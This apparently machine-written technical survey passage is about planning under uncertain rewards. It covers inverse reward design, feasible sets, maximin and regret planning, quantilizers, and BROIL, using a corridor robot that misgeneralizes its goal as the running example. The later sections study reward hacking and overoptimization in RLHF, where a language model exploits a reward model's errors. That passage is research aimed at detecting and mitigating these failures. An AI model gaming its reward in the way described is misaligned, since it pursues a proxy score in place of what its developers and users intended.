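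It also helped when a sensor was misleading. The robot's two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test maps one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A literal planner could head for the lava if the designer's reward relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified correctly. The problem of the coin and the wall is similar, except that once the coin has moved, no place in the corridor satisfies both candidate rewards.

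A harder version of the experiment removed the terrain labels. For each cell, the robot instead saw 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, although nobody had defined a feature for it, because rewards that fitted the familiar terrain assigned different values to lava's unusual readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as "target", and the robot had to plan with that label.

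These successes come from small maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

### Asking about the remaining candidates

In active inverse reward design, the program shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which produces the best behaviour in a given environment. It chooses the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, then uses the answer to update the probability of each possible reward.

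In the original version, all the questions were about one environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses a batch of environments that the robot encounters in use, and the person answers the same question separately for each. Until the answers have settled the reward, the robot plans cautiously, for instance by valuing each state at the average of its possible rewards minus their variance.

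In 12-by-12 grid worlds, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. Liampas's method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. With batches of ten environments, one question answered once in each environment was enough. This fits Amin and Singh's argument that the variety of environments matters more than the amount of data. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the method needed about 40 answers.

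A program that knew the true reward supplied all these answers. A real person would have to judge each candidate by watching what it makes the robot do, and would make mistakes. The cautious planner also tended to stay near its starting point while it was uncertain, sometimes ignoring routes that were safe and rewarding.

Liampas presents the method as a remedy for much of goal misgeneralization. In the corridor example, as soon as the robot met a corridor with the coin in cell 1, it could learn which reward was intended by asking a question that compares $R_{\text{coin}}$ with $R_{\text{wall}}$. But Liampas's robot computes its routes from the inferred reward, so the experiments don't test whether a policy that has already learned to head for the wall would change its behaviour.

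### Sets without probabilities

Inverse reward design needs a prior over rewards, which is hard to justify for features nobody has thought about. Recent work often drops the probabilities and keeps the feasible set, which is the set of all rewards consistent with the evidence.

Lazzati and Metelli turn each piece of evidence into a constraint. "This demonstration is optimal" rules out every reward under which some other policy would do better, and "the second attempt was at least as good as the first" rules out every reward that scores the first one higher. The feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. Lazzati and Metelli then choose the output $x$, such as a policy, whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task:

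$$\mathcal{I} = \min_{x}\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

For planning, the loss $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the regret of policy $x$ under reward $r$, so the uninformativeness is the minimax regret over the set of possible rewards. Suppose only $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{\text{wall}}$ remain. In the training corridors, the uninformativeness is 0. With the coin in cell 1 and no discounting, the robot's best policy is to choose its direction at random, and the uninformativeness is 0.5. Engineers who computed both values before deployment would know that the recordings were good enough for the old corridors but not for the new building.

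Demonstrators are rarely perfect. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return by at most a declared amount $\epsilon^k$, and keep the rewards that respect all these limits:

$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{k} \left\{\, r : \max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi^k) \le \epsilon^k \right\}$$

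Adding another demonstrator never enlarges this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions that nobody has yet demonstrated and has a small enough declared shortfall. With enough coverage, the set can come close to the rewards that would make an ideal demonstrator optimal, even if no real demonstrator is nearly ideal. They report that experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

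The constant reward satisfies any such upper limit, since no demonstrator falls short under it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also covers demonstrators whose shortfall has a known lower limit. If that limit is above zero, it excludes the constant reward.

### Caution about poorly recorded states

Some methods that learn "conservative" rewards don't consider a range of human intentions. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to learn a reward from a fixed collection of recordings, without acting in the real environment. The recordings cover only some situations, so the learned reward may accidentally give high scores to states that nobody visited.

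CLARE first fits a dynamics model to recordings from an expert and from less skilled performers. It then alternates between two steps. It raises the reward of recorded actions where the dynamics model seems accurate and lowers the reward of whatever the current policy does in simulation. Then it improves the policy in simulation under the new reward. This keeps the policy close to situations that the data cover.

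Yue and colleagues derive a limit on how far the learned policy $\pi$ can fall short of the expert $\pi^E$. Let $J$ be the average discounted reward per step, $\hat P$ the learned dynamics, and $D$ the total variation distance. Write $\hat\rho^{\pi}$ for how often the policy visits each state and action in simulation, $\rho^E$ for the expert's true frequencies and $\tilde\rho^E$ for those in the recordings. Then

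$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^{\pi}}\!\left[D(P, \hat P)\right] + 2D(\hat\rho^{\pi}, \tilde\rho^E) + 2D(\tilde\rho^E, \rho^E)$$

The terms measure errors in the dynamics model where the policy goes, departures from the recorded behaviour, and the gap between the recordings and the expert's actual behaviour. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the model error is multiplied by 18, which is why CLARE avoids places where the model is unreliable.

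Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on simulated robots that walk, hop or run. CLARE outscored five alternatives in 11 of 12 combinations of task and data. Its advantage was largest when half the data came from random behaviour. On one walking task with such data, CLARE scored 2,874 and the best alternative scored 257.

The limit holds for any true reward between −1 and 1, because a policy that closely copies the expert earns nearly the same as the expert under any such reward. CLARE can therefore do well without knowing why the expert acted that way. But in a corridor with the coin in cell 1, there is no recorded behaviour to copy, and CLARE has kept only one of the rewards that fitted the recordings. Its caution might discourage the robot from entering unfamiliar states, but it doesn't lead the robot to check whether the expert wanted the coin.

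### Where the inference fails

All methods that keep a range of rewards depend on the range including a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this can fail when rewards are linear and the robot describes terrain by its colour. Suppose the features are amounts of red, green and blue, lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, an equal mixture of red and green light. A linear reward must then score the target as the sum of lava and grass. If lava is worth −10 and grass −0.2, the target is worth −10.2, even if the designer wants the robot to reach it. More evidence can't correct this, and it can make the robot confident in whichever wrong reward best fits that evidence.

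The robot may also lack a feature that matters. In the experiment without terrain labels, lava gave unusual readings, so the candidate rewards scored it differently. If a sensor gave the same readings for lava as for dirt, every candidate would score them equally, and even a very cautious planner would cross the lava. The corridor robot would have the same problem if it couldn't detect the coin. Its candidate rewards might assign different values to the wall, but none of them could depend on the coin.

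Inverse reward design also relies on a model of the designer, which can be wrong. It assumes that she checked her reward in the environment the robot uses as $\tilde M$. Suppose the engineers' files include a map with lava that she never looked at, and the robot assumes she did. It will conclude from the missing penalty that she doesn't mind lava, and will become more certain than it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes.

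Skalse and colleagues raise the same concern about other kinds of evidence. Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and the frequency of mistakes shows how close they are. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. They note that human demonstrations are rarely perfect and rarely follow the standard models of imperfection.

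Feasible sets avoid some assumptions about noise, but they can exclude the true reward if engineers set too low a limit on the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a distracted demonstrator wants the coin in cell 1 but walks to the wall in three trials out of ten. Without discounting, her shortfall under $R_{\text{coin}}$ is 0.3. If the engineers assume it is at most 0.1, they exclude $R_{\text{coin}}$. Among rewards that depend only on the coin and the wall, with the larger of the two set to 1, all those left in the set assign the wall at least two thirds as much reward as the coin.

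Contradictory constraints sometimes rule out every possible reward, which at least alerts the engineers to a mistake. Here the set has shrunk but some rewards remain, so the engineers could easily take the error for progress.

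## What does planning for the worst reward in a set make an agent do?

The corridor robot still has to choose a plan after narrowing down its candidate rewards as far as the evidence allows. If it plans for the worst reward in the set, it may serve several possible goals at once or do nothing at all. The outcome depends on which rewards are in the set and on seemingly minor details, such as whether scores start from 0 or from 2.

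### Hedging between two goals

Suppose the coin lies some distance from the wall, and the trial no longer ends at the first destination, so the robot can visit both. $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{\text{wall}}$ fit the training recordings equally well. The scores below are invented and include the extra time and energy of visiting both.

| Plan | Score under "coin" | Score under "wall" | Worst score | Largest regret |
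|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin and minimax regret both select the combined trip. That plan does fairly well under each hypothesis, though it isn't the best under either. A robot that was 95% sure of "wall" and maximised its average score would go straight to the wall, because that plan averages 0.95 and the combined trip averages 0.71. Maximin and minimax regret ignore these probabilities, so a robot using either rule would still fetch the coin.

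If the robot can randomize, it can do slightly better by making the combined trip five times in six and going only to the wall one time in six. Its expected score is then 0.75 under both hypotheses.

Regan and Boutilier extend this reasoning to sets with infinitely many rewards, such as all those within an upper and a lower limit for each state and action. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies $f(s,a)$, the average discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its return under a reward $r$ is $r \cdot f$, the sum of $r(s,a)f(s,a)$ over all states and actions. A rival policy with frequencies $g$ beats it by $r \cdot g - r \cdot f$, the pairwise regret. The policy's largest regret is the largest such gap over every rival and every reward in the set. This gap occurs under what is called the witness reward, against the best policy for that reward, called the witness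 policy.

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm adds witnesses one at a time. Suppose it starts with only $R_{\text{coin}}$. The best plan is then "coin only", which has no regret under that reward. The algorithm searches the whole set for the reward that gives this plan the most regret and finds $R_{\text{wall}}$, under which going only to the wall would have scored 1 more. Given both witnesses, the best of the four plans is the combined trip. The algorithm searches again, finds no regret larger than 0.3, and stops.

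Each search for a witness is slow, so the exact method works only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tested a faster approximation, whose average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

### When one more hypothesis stops the robot

Every coin in the recordings lay at the wall, so the recordings also fit a third reward. It gives 1 for reaching the wall and -1 for taking a coin anywhere else, perhaps because the coin belongs to somebody.

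| Plan | Score under the third reward | Worst score of three | Largest regret of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin only | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Staying put now ties with "wall only" as the best plan under both rules. The third reward has this effect just by being in the set, even if it is unlikely. This is one way a cautious planner can end up staying near its starting point, as Liampas found in his grid worlds.

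The robot can break the tie by choosing at random. If it goes only to the wall six times in eleven and makes the combined trip the other five, its expected score is at least 0.41 under all three rewards. But nearly half the time, it would take coins that may belong to somebody, which the engineers might not accept despite the good average.

Asking a question could help the robot more than randomising. The combined trip does worst under the third reward, so the robot could usefully ask whether it may take a coin that isn't at the wall. If the answer is yes, the combined trip becomes the best plan again.

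Regan and Boutilier choose their questions in a similar way. Each question is whether the reward for one state and action is above some value. The program selects rewards that are still very uncertain and that affect its current plan or the witness policy, since answers about other rewards wouldn't reduce regret. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total length. Always halving the widest range cut this to 16%, but reduced regret more slowly.

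They also tested a problem with 900 unknown rewards, in which a program divides computing resources between two servers. After 200 questions, regret was almost zero, and the program had asked about only 12% of the rewards. When maximin guided the questions instead, they covered 68% of the rewards and produced worse policies. A simulated user who knew the true reward gave all the answers, so these figures don't account for human mistakes. The program also can't ask about a coin away from the wall unless someone has listed that as a separate case.

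### Arbitrary constants and reference points

Amin and Singh noted that no experiment can determine a reward's scale or the constant added to it. Both can still change what an agent does when it plans for the worst reward in a set.

If we return to the first two hypotheses and add 2 to every score under "coin", the four plans score 2, 3, 2.9 and 2 under that hypothesis, and fetching only the coin is still the best of them by the same margin. But the worst scores become 1 for "wall only", 0 for "coin only", 0.7 for the combined trip and 0 for staying put, so maximin now sends the robot to the wall. Every plan now scores higher under "coin" than under "wall", so the worst case always comes from "wall" and the robot plans as if "wall" were the only possibility.

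Minimax regret still selects the combined trip, because it compares plans under one reward at a time and the added 2 cancels out. But it is sensitive to scale. If the engineers instead multiply the original "coin" scores by 20, the combined trip falls 2 points short of the best plan under "coin". The largest shortfall from fetching only the coin is 1 point, under "wall", so minimax regret selects that plan. Maximin still selects the combined trip.

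The planner can remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting a reference point from each plan's score, namely the score of some fixed behaviour or result under the same reward. It then applies maximin to the differences. If the reference is staying put, the added 2 cancels out and the robot makes the combined trip again.

The choice of reference affects which plan maximin selects, though. Suppose the engineers use the robot's old habit of going to the wall, evaluated in the new building. Under "wall", the combined trip is then 0.3 worse than the reference, while the habit is never worse because it is the reference, so maximin selects the habit. Suppose instead that the reference is the robot's average result in training, which is similar to what worked best for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In training the robot got the coin and reached the wall on every trial, so this reference scores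 1 under either hypothesis, and maximin selects the combined trip.

Measuring reward against an existing behaviour guarantees that the robot will do at least as well as that behaviour under every reward in the set. This is useful if the behaviour is acceptable, but it also gives the robot a reason to keep a bad habit whenever the habit scores well under one of the candidate rewards. Engineers still have to set the scale of the rewards relative to each other, for example by deciding how much a coin under one hypothesis is worth compared with a wall under another.

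### Why the reward must stay fixed during a trial

The combined trip works as a hedge only if the adversary must choose one hypothesis and keep it, because the robot is then always rewarded at one of its two stops. If the adversary may switch at each step, it can use "wall" when the robot takes the coin and "coin" when the robot reaches the wall. The robot then gets no reward at either stop, so the combined trip's worst score falls from 0.7 to 0. All four plans now tie, and maximin gives the robot no reason to leave its starting cell.

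A rectangular reward set lets the adversary choose the reward of each state, or of each state and action, separately. The same independence between states makes rectangular sets of dynamics easy to plan with. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, and the dynamics are known, maximin amounts to replacing every reward with its lowest possible value and planning as usual. A coupled set links the rewards of different states, so a low reward for the coin can imply a high one for the wall.

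*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a planner can lose this link by accident. If it applies the robust Bellman equation to a coupled reward set, it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing the original, meaning one in which each state's reward varies independently. That set may be much larger. An engineer could therefore specify exactly the two hypotheses in the first table, run a standard robust planner and get a robot that stays put. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that ignores uncertainty about the reward may drive to the wrong destination, while one that plans with a rectangular set may be so cautious that it never approaches the right one.

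Taking the worst reward separately at each step does less harm when the task is to avoid a danger, such as the lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' maps. But a robot choosing between goals needs a goal with some value, and this method removes a goal's value if it is worthless under even one candidate reward.

Minimax regret can still hedge on a rectangular set if the reward stays fixed throughout the trial. The set also contains a reward under which neither destination counts and one under which both do. The combined trip is best or tied for best under both of these rewards, so its largest regret is still 0.3.

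### Worst-case rewards as a penalty on the policy

A planner doesn't always need to search for the worst reward, because adding a simple penalty, which is called regularization, can have the same effect. Many reinforcement learning programs already do this to keep an agent exploring, usually by rewarding entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that planning for the worst reward in a rectangular set is equivalent to regularization when the dynamics are known. Suppose the engineers store a reward $r_0$, and in state $s$ the adversary can add a list of changes $x$, one for each action, whose total length $\lVert x \rVert$ is at most $\alpha$. The adversary does most damage by lowering the rewards of the actions the policy takes most often, which costs the agent

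$$-\min_{\lVert x \rVert \le \alpha} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,x(a) = \alpha\,\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert$$

The worst-case value therefore satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation with this penalty subtracted in each state:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right] - \alpha\,\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert$$

The length of $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it divides its choices equally between two. Suppose two actions end the trial with stored rewards of 1 and 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Always taking the first has a worst-case value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while choosing between them with equal probability has a worst-case value of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The agent gives up a little stored reward so that the adversary can't concentrate its changes on one action. Planning this way converges as fast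 as planning without pessimism.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a related result for a wide class of penalties. The best policy under a penalised objective is also optimal for some worst-case reward. In this version, the adversary can choose any reward but is penalised for moving away from the stored one, and the penalty in the policy's objective determines by how much.

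So agents trained with an entropy bonus are already pessimistic about their rewards, in a technical sense. This does little to protect them from a wrong goal, because the pessimism is about departures from the stored reward in general and not about any particular alternative goal. If the engineers stored $R_{\text{wall}}$, a small bonus makes the robot's route to the wall less predictable. A very large bonus makes the robot move almost at random, and it may then reach the coin by luck.

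The set that corresponds to an entropy bonus is also hard to interpret as a range of human intentions, because what people want from a robot doesn't normally depend on how often the robot does it. Derman and colleagues calculate that this set raises the reward of each action by at least $\ln(1/\pi(a \mid s))$, so the possible rewards change whenever the policy does.

Gadot and colleagues derive a similar penalty for a coupled set. Suppose the adversary can change the whole reward function by a total length of at most $\alpha$, counted over all states and actions together. The worst-case return of a policy with visitation frequencies $f$ is then

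$$r_0 \cdot f - \alpha\,\lVert f \rVert$$

The penalty now depends on where the agent spends its time. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0.95, the discounted number of steps is 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Ignoring travel, an agent that stays in the first room has a worst-case return of 10 − 1 = 9. If it divides its time equally between the rooms, the stored return falls to 9.75, but the penalty falls to 0.71, so the worst case rises to 9.04. This adversary is less powerful than a rectangular one because it has a single budget for all the rooms. But spreading visits across rooms is not the same as serving two specific goals, because nothing in the set marks the coin's cell as more important than any other.

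### Building the set around a proxy

Engineers often have a reward they know is imperfect but no list of alternatives. Several methods define the set by how far the true reward could be from this proxy. Most of them also need a reference policy that is already reasonably safe, such as recorded human behaviour.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is an early example. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, motivates it with a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash. A program that looks for the highest possible score may find a strategy nobody would accept. A quantilizer instead ranks the behaviours in a reference distribution by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random, preserving their relative probabilities.

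It never chooses any behaviour more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference does. So for any hidden cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[c]$$

Suppose people operating the robot break a machine worth 100 once in a thousand trials, for an average cost of 0.1 per trial. With $q = 0.5$, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.2. A robot that maximised the proxy might break the machine every time if that gave the best score.

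Quantilizing is worst-case planning over a set of rewards. Each reward is the proxy minus a hidden penalty, and the set includes every penalty whose average under the reference distribution is acceptable. The engineers don't need to know the penalty, but they must choose $q$ and a reference distribution whose average penalty they can accept. The bound weakens quickly if the robot quantilizes each step separately. With $q = 0.5$, a sequence of ten choices can become up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference.

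In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) describe how good a proxy is by its correlation with the true reward, which they assume is $r$ across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Their method trains on the proxy but penalises the agent for visiting states and actions with different frequencies from the reference policy. The penalty is heavier when the correlation is lower.

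Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and apply maximin to every reward that has this correlation with the proxy. They fix the mean and spread of all these rewards under the reference policy, which removes the arbitrary constants and scales. Let $\hat R$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. With the other rewards scaled in the same way, the worst-case score of a policy $\pi$ is

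$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's visits differ from the reference policy's, and is largest when the agent often does things that the reference policy rarely does. The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The second term allows for an unknown part, which the adversary chooses to penalise behaviour that is unusual compared with the reference policy's.

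In a simplified example, the agent's only choice in each trial is how the trial ends. Suppose the reference policy gets both the coin and the wall in 40% of trials, neither in 40%, only the coin in 10% and only the wall in 10%. The proxy rewards reaching the wall, while the engineers want the coin. Under the reference policy, the correlation between reaching the wall and getting the coin is 0.6. A policy that always goes only to the wall has a worst-case score of −1.66, because the reference policy rarely does this. A policy that always gets both has a worst-case score of 0.03. The best policy always reaches the wall but gets the coin in only 80% of trials, which is how often the reference policy gets the coin when it reaches the wall. Its worst-case score is 0.6, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ would behave the same way.

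The robot fetches the coin here only because the reference policy usually does so on its way to the wall. The calculation gives no special weight to coins, because the set contains both rewards that penalise them and rewards that favour them.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments, including simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. Their method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours their method, because it uses the same kind of reward set that the method trains on. Liu and colleagues also excluded from the scores any trials in which a policy visited states and actions that the reference policy never visits, and reported the share of such visits separately. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad in these cases.

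Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This can prevent the adversary from using implausible rewards, and an engineer can see which weights would do the most damage. In tests, its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

Both correlation methods require a proxy, a reference policy and a value for $r$. Measuring $r$ directly requires knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. The values they chose were between 0.3 and 0.9. In the original corridors, the coin was always at the wall, so if the engineers could measure the correlation between $R_{\text{wall}}$ and $R_{\text{coin}}$, they would find $r = 1$. At that value the penalty disappears, and the robot optimizes the proxy alone. The guarantee also covers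 only states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits, which may exclude a building where the coin has moved.

Distance from the proxy can also be measured as an angle. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a common pattern in which training on a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. If we treat a policy's visitation frequencies as a point in space, a reward is a direction, and the return grows as the point moves in that direction. The set contains every reward of a given size within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, ignoring differences that change every policy's return equally, such as an added constant.

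This gives a rule for when to stop training. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could lower the true return if $\varphi + \theta$ is more than 90 degrees. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training stops before the first step that is more than 60 degrees away from the proxy. Stopping always gives up some proxy reward, and it also gives up some true reward if further training would have increased it.

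Engineers have to know an upper limit on $\theta$ to use the rule. In a simplified space with one axis for coins taken and another for walls reached, $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{\text{wall}}$ are at right angles. A set around $R_{\text{wall}}$ needs $\theta = 90$ degrees to include $R_{\text{coin}}$, so training stops unless the next step points exactly along the proxy. A reward that penalises coins is at the same angle to $R_{\text{wall}}$, so it is also in the set. The rule can stop the robot from learning to go to the wall but can't teach it to fetch the coin.

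### Weighing the worst cases by probability

The third reward in the corridor made staying put as good as any other plan because maximin and minimax regret give an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, or BROIL, reduces this influence by mixing a policy's average score with its average over the worst few percent of possibilities. The original BROIL paper, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), reports better overall performance than either maximin or simply maximising the average. Its objective is

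$$\max_{\pi}\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\psi(\pi, R)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}\left[\psi(\pi, R)\right]$$

Here $\psi(\pi, R)$ is the policy's score under reward $R$. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average score over the worst tail, whose size depends on $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent considers only the overall average, and with $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the tail.

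Suppose the robot gives "coin" and "wall" a probability of 45% each and the third reward 10%. The table shows how the four plans do on average and in the worst 20% and 10% of cases.

| Plan | Average score | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin only | 0.35 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 20% tail, the combined trip is the best of the four plans for any $\lambda$. The possible loss from taking someone's coin still counts, but the tail also includes more likely cases that offset it. With a 10% tail, the third reward makes up the whole tail for any plan that takes the coin. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the combined trip then scores 0.20 and going only to the wall scores 0.28, so the robot leaves the coin.

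Such a plan can be hard to compute. Benyamine and colleagues studied ways of summarising a policy's uncertain results that depend only on the probability of each result. They proved that, under mild conditions, only the worst case, the best case and the average allow a planner to work one step at a time with a Bellman equation. Their proof concerns uncertain dynamics with known rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to BROIL. When the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states and actions, BROIL avoids step-by-step planning by solving a linear program for the whole policy at once. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts BROIL's objective to continuous states and actions and unknown dynamics.

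BROIL also needs a probability for every candidate reward, a value for $\lambda$ and a tail size. Inferring the probabilities from demonstrations usually requires solving a planning problem many times, which is slow for complex tasks. In the corridor, the recordings fit all three rewards equally well, so the third reward's 10% probability would have to come from the engineers' prior beliefs. That probability keeps the robot from either ignoring the third reward or planning only for it.

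## Does pessimism about a learned reward model work for language models?

BROIL's probabilities are impractical to compute for a large language model, so developers use estimates of uncertainty that take less computation. They can train several reward models and see where the scores differ, or measure how unusual an answer is.

Uncertain dynamics matter little when a language model writes a single answer. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, therefore apply pessimism to the reward alone. Dynamics become uncertain once the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the reply from a website or a person can't be known in advance.

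### How optimization finds a reward model's errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model $r$ so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

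An answer that scores one point more than its rival has a predicted 73% chance of winning. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so each reward model may add its own constant to the scores for a prompt. Such constants would distort a minimum taken across several models, as they distorted maximin in the corridor. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

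Developers can optimize against the reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes $N$ answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL divergence (relative entropy) measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For best-of-N selection, this divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for $N = 16$ and 5.2 for $N = 512$.

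Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 200 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then flawed 8% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 512 is flawed 92% of the time.

This failure is called overoptimization. The reward model's score keeps rising, while the true quality rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score roughly follows

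$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and has disappeared by about 55. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that never train a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

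More human comparisons allow more optimization, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare the problem to picking the best of many random numbers using noisy comparisons. They derive that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization has no more information to use and risks exploiting errors. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the largest achievable gain by only about a quarter.

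### Ways to lower an uncertain score

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of reward models $R_1, \ldots, R_k$ on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the mean score with two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\min_i R_i(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\mu(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2(x,y)$$

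A lower confidence bound needs only one reward model and some measure $\alpha$ of how uncertain its score is:

$$r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Hahami and colleagues derive another rule from a worst case. Let $p$ be the distribution of scores that the ensemble gives an answer. An adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays for the KL divergence between them:

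$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

To see how these rules change a ranking, suppose ten reward models score a familiar answer and a strange one. Five give the familiar answer 1.8 and five give it 2.2. Eight give the strange answer 4 and two give it −2. The lower confidence bound uses only one model, which scores the familiar answer 2.2 with $\alpha = 0.2$ and the strange answer 4 with $\alpha = 3$, and we set $\lambda = 1$.

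| Rule | Familiar answer | Strange answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | −2.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.98 | −0.08 |
| KL worst case, $\beta = 1$ | 1.98 | −0.40 |
| KL worst case, $\beta = 10$ | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Lower confidence bound | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The strange answer wins on the mean but loses under most of the pessimistic rules. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 99% of the weight on the two models that give it lower scores. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for changing the weights is so large that the strange answer still wins. Engineers therefore have to decide how much two models out of ten should count when they disagree with the rest.

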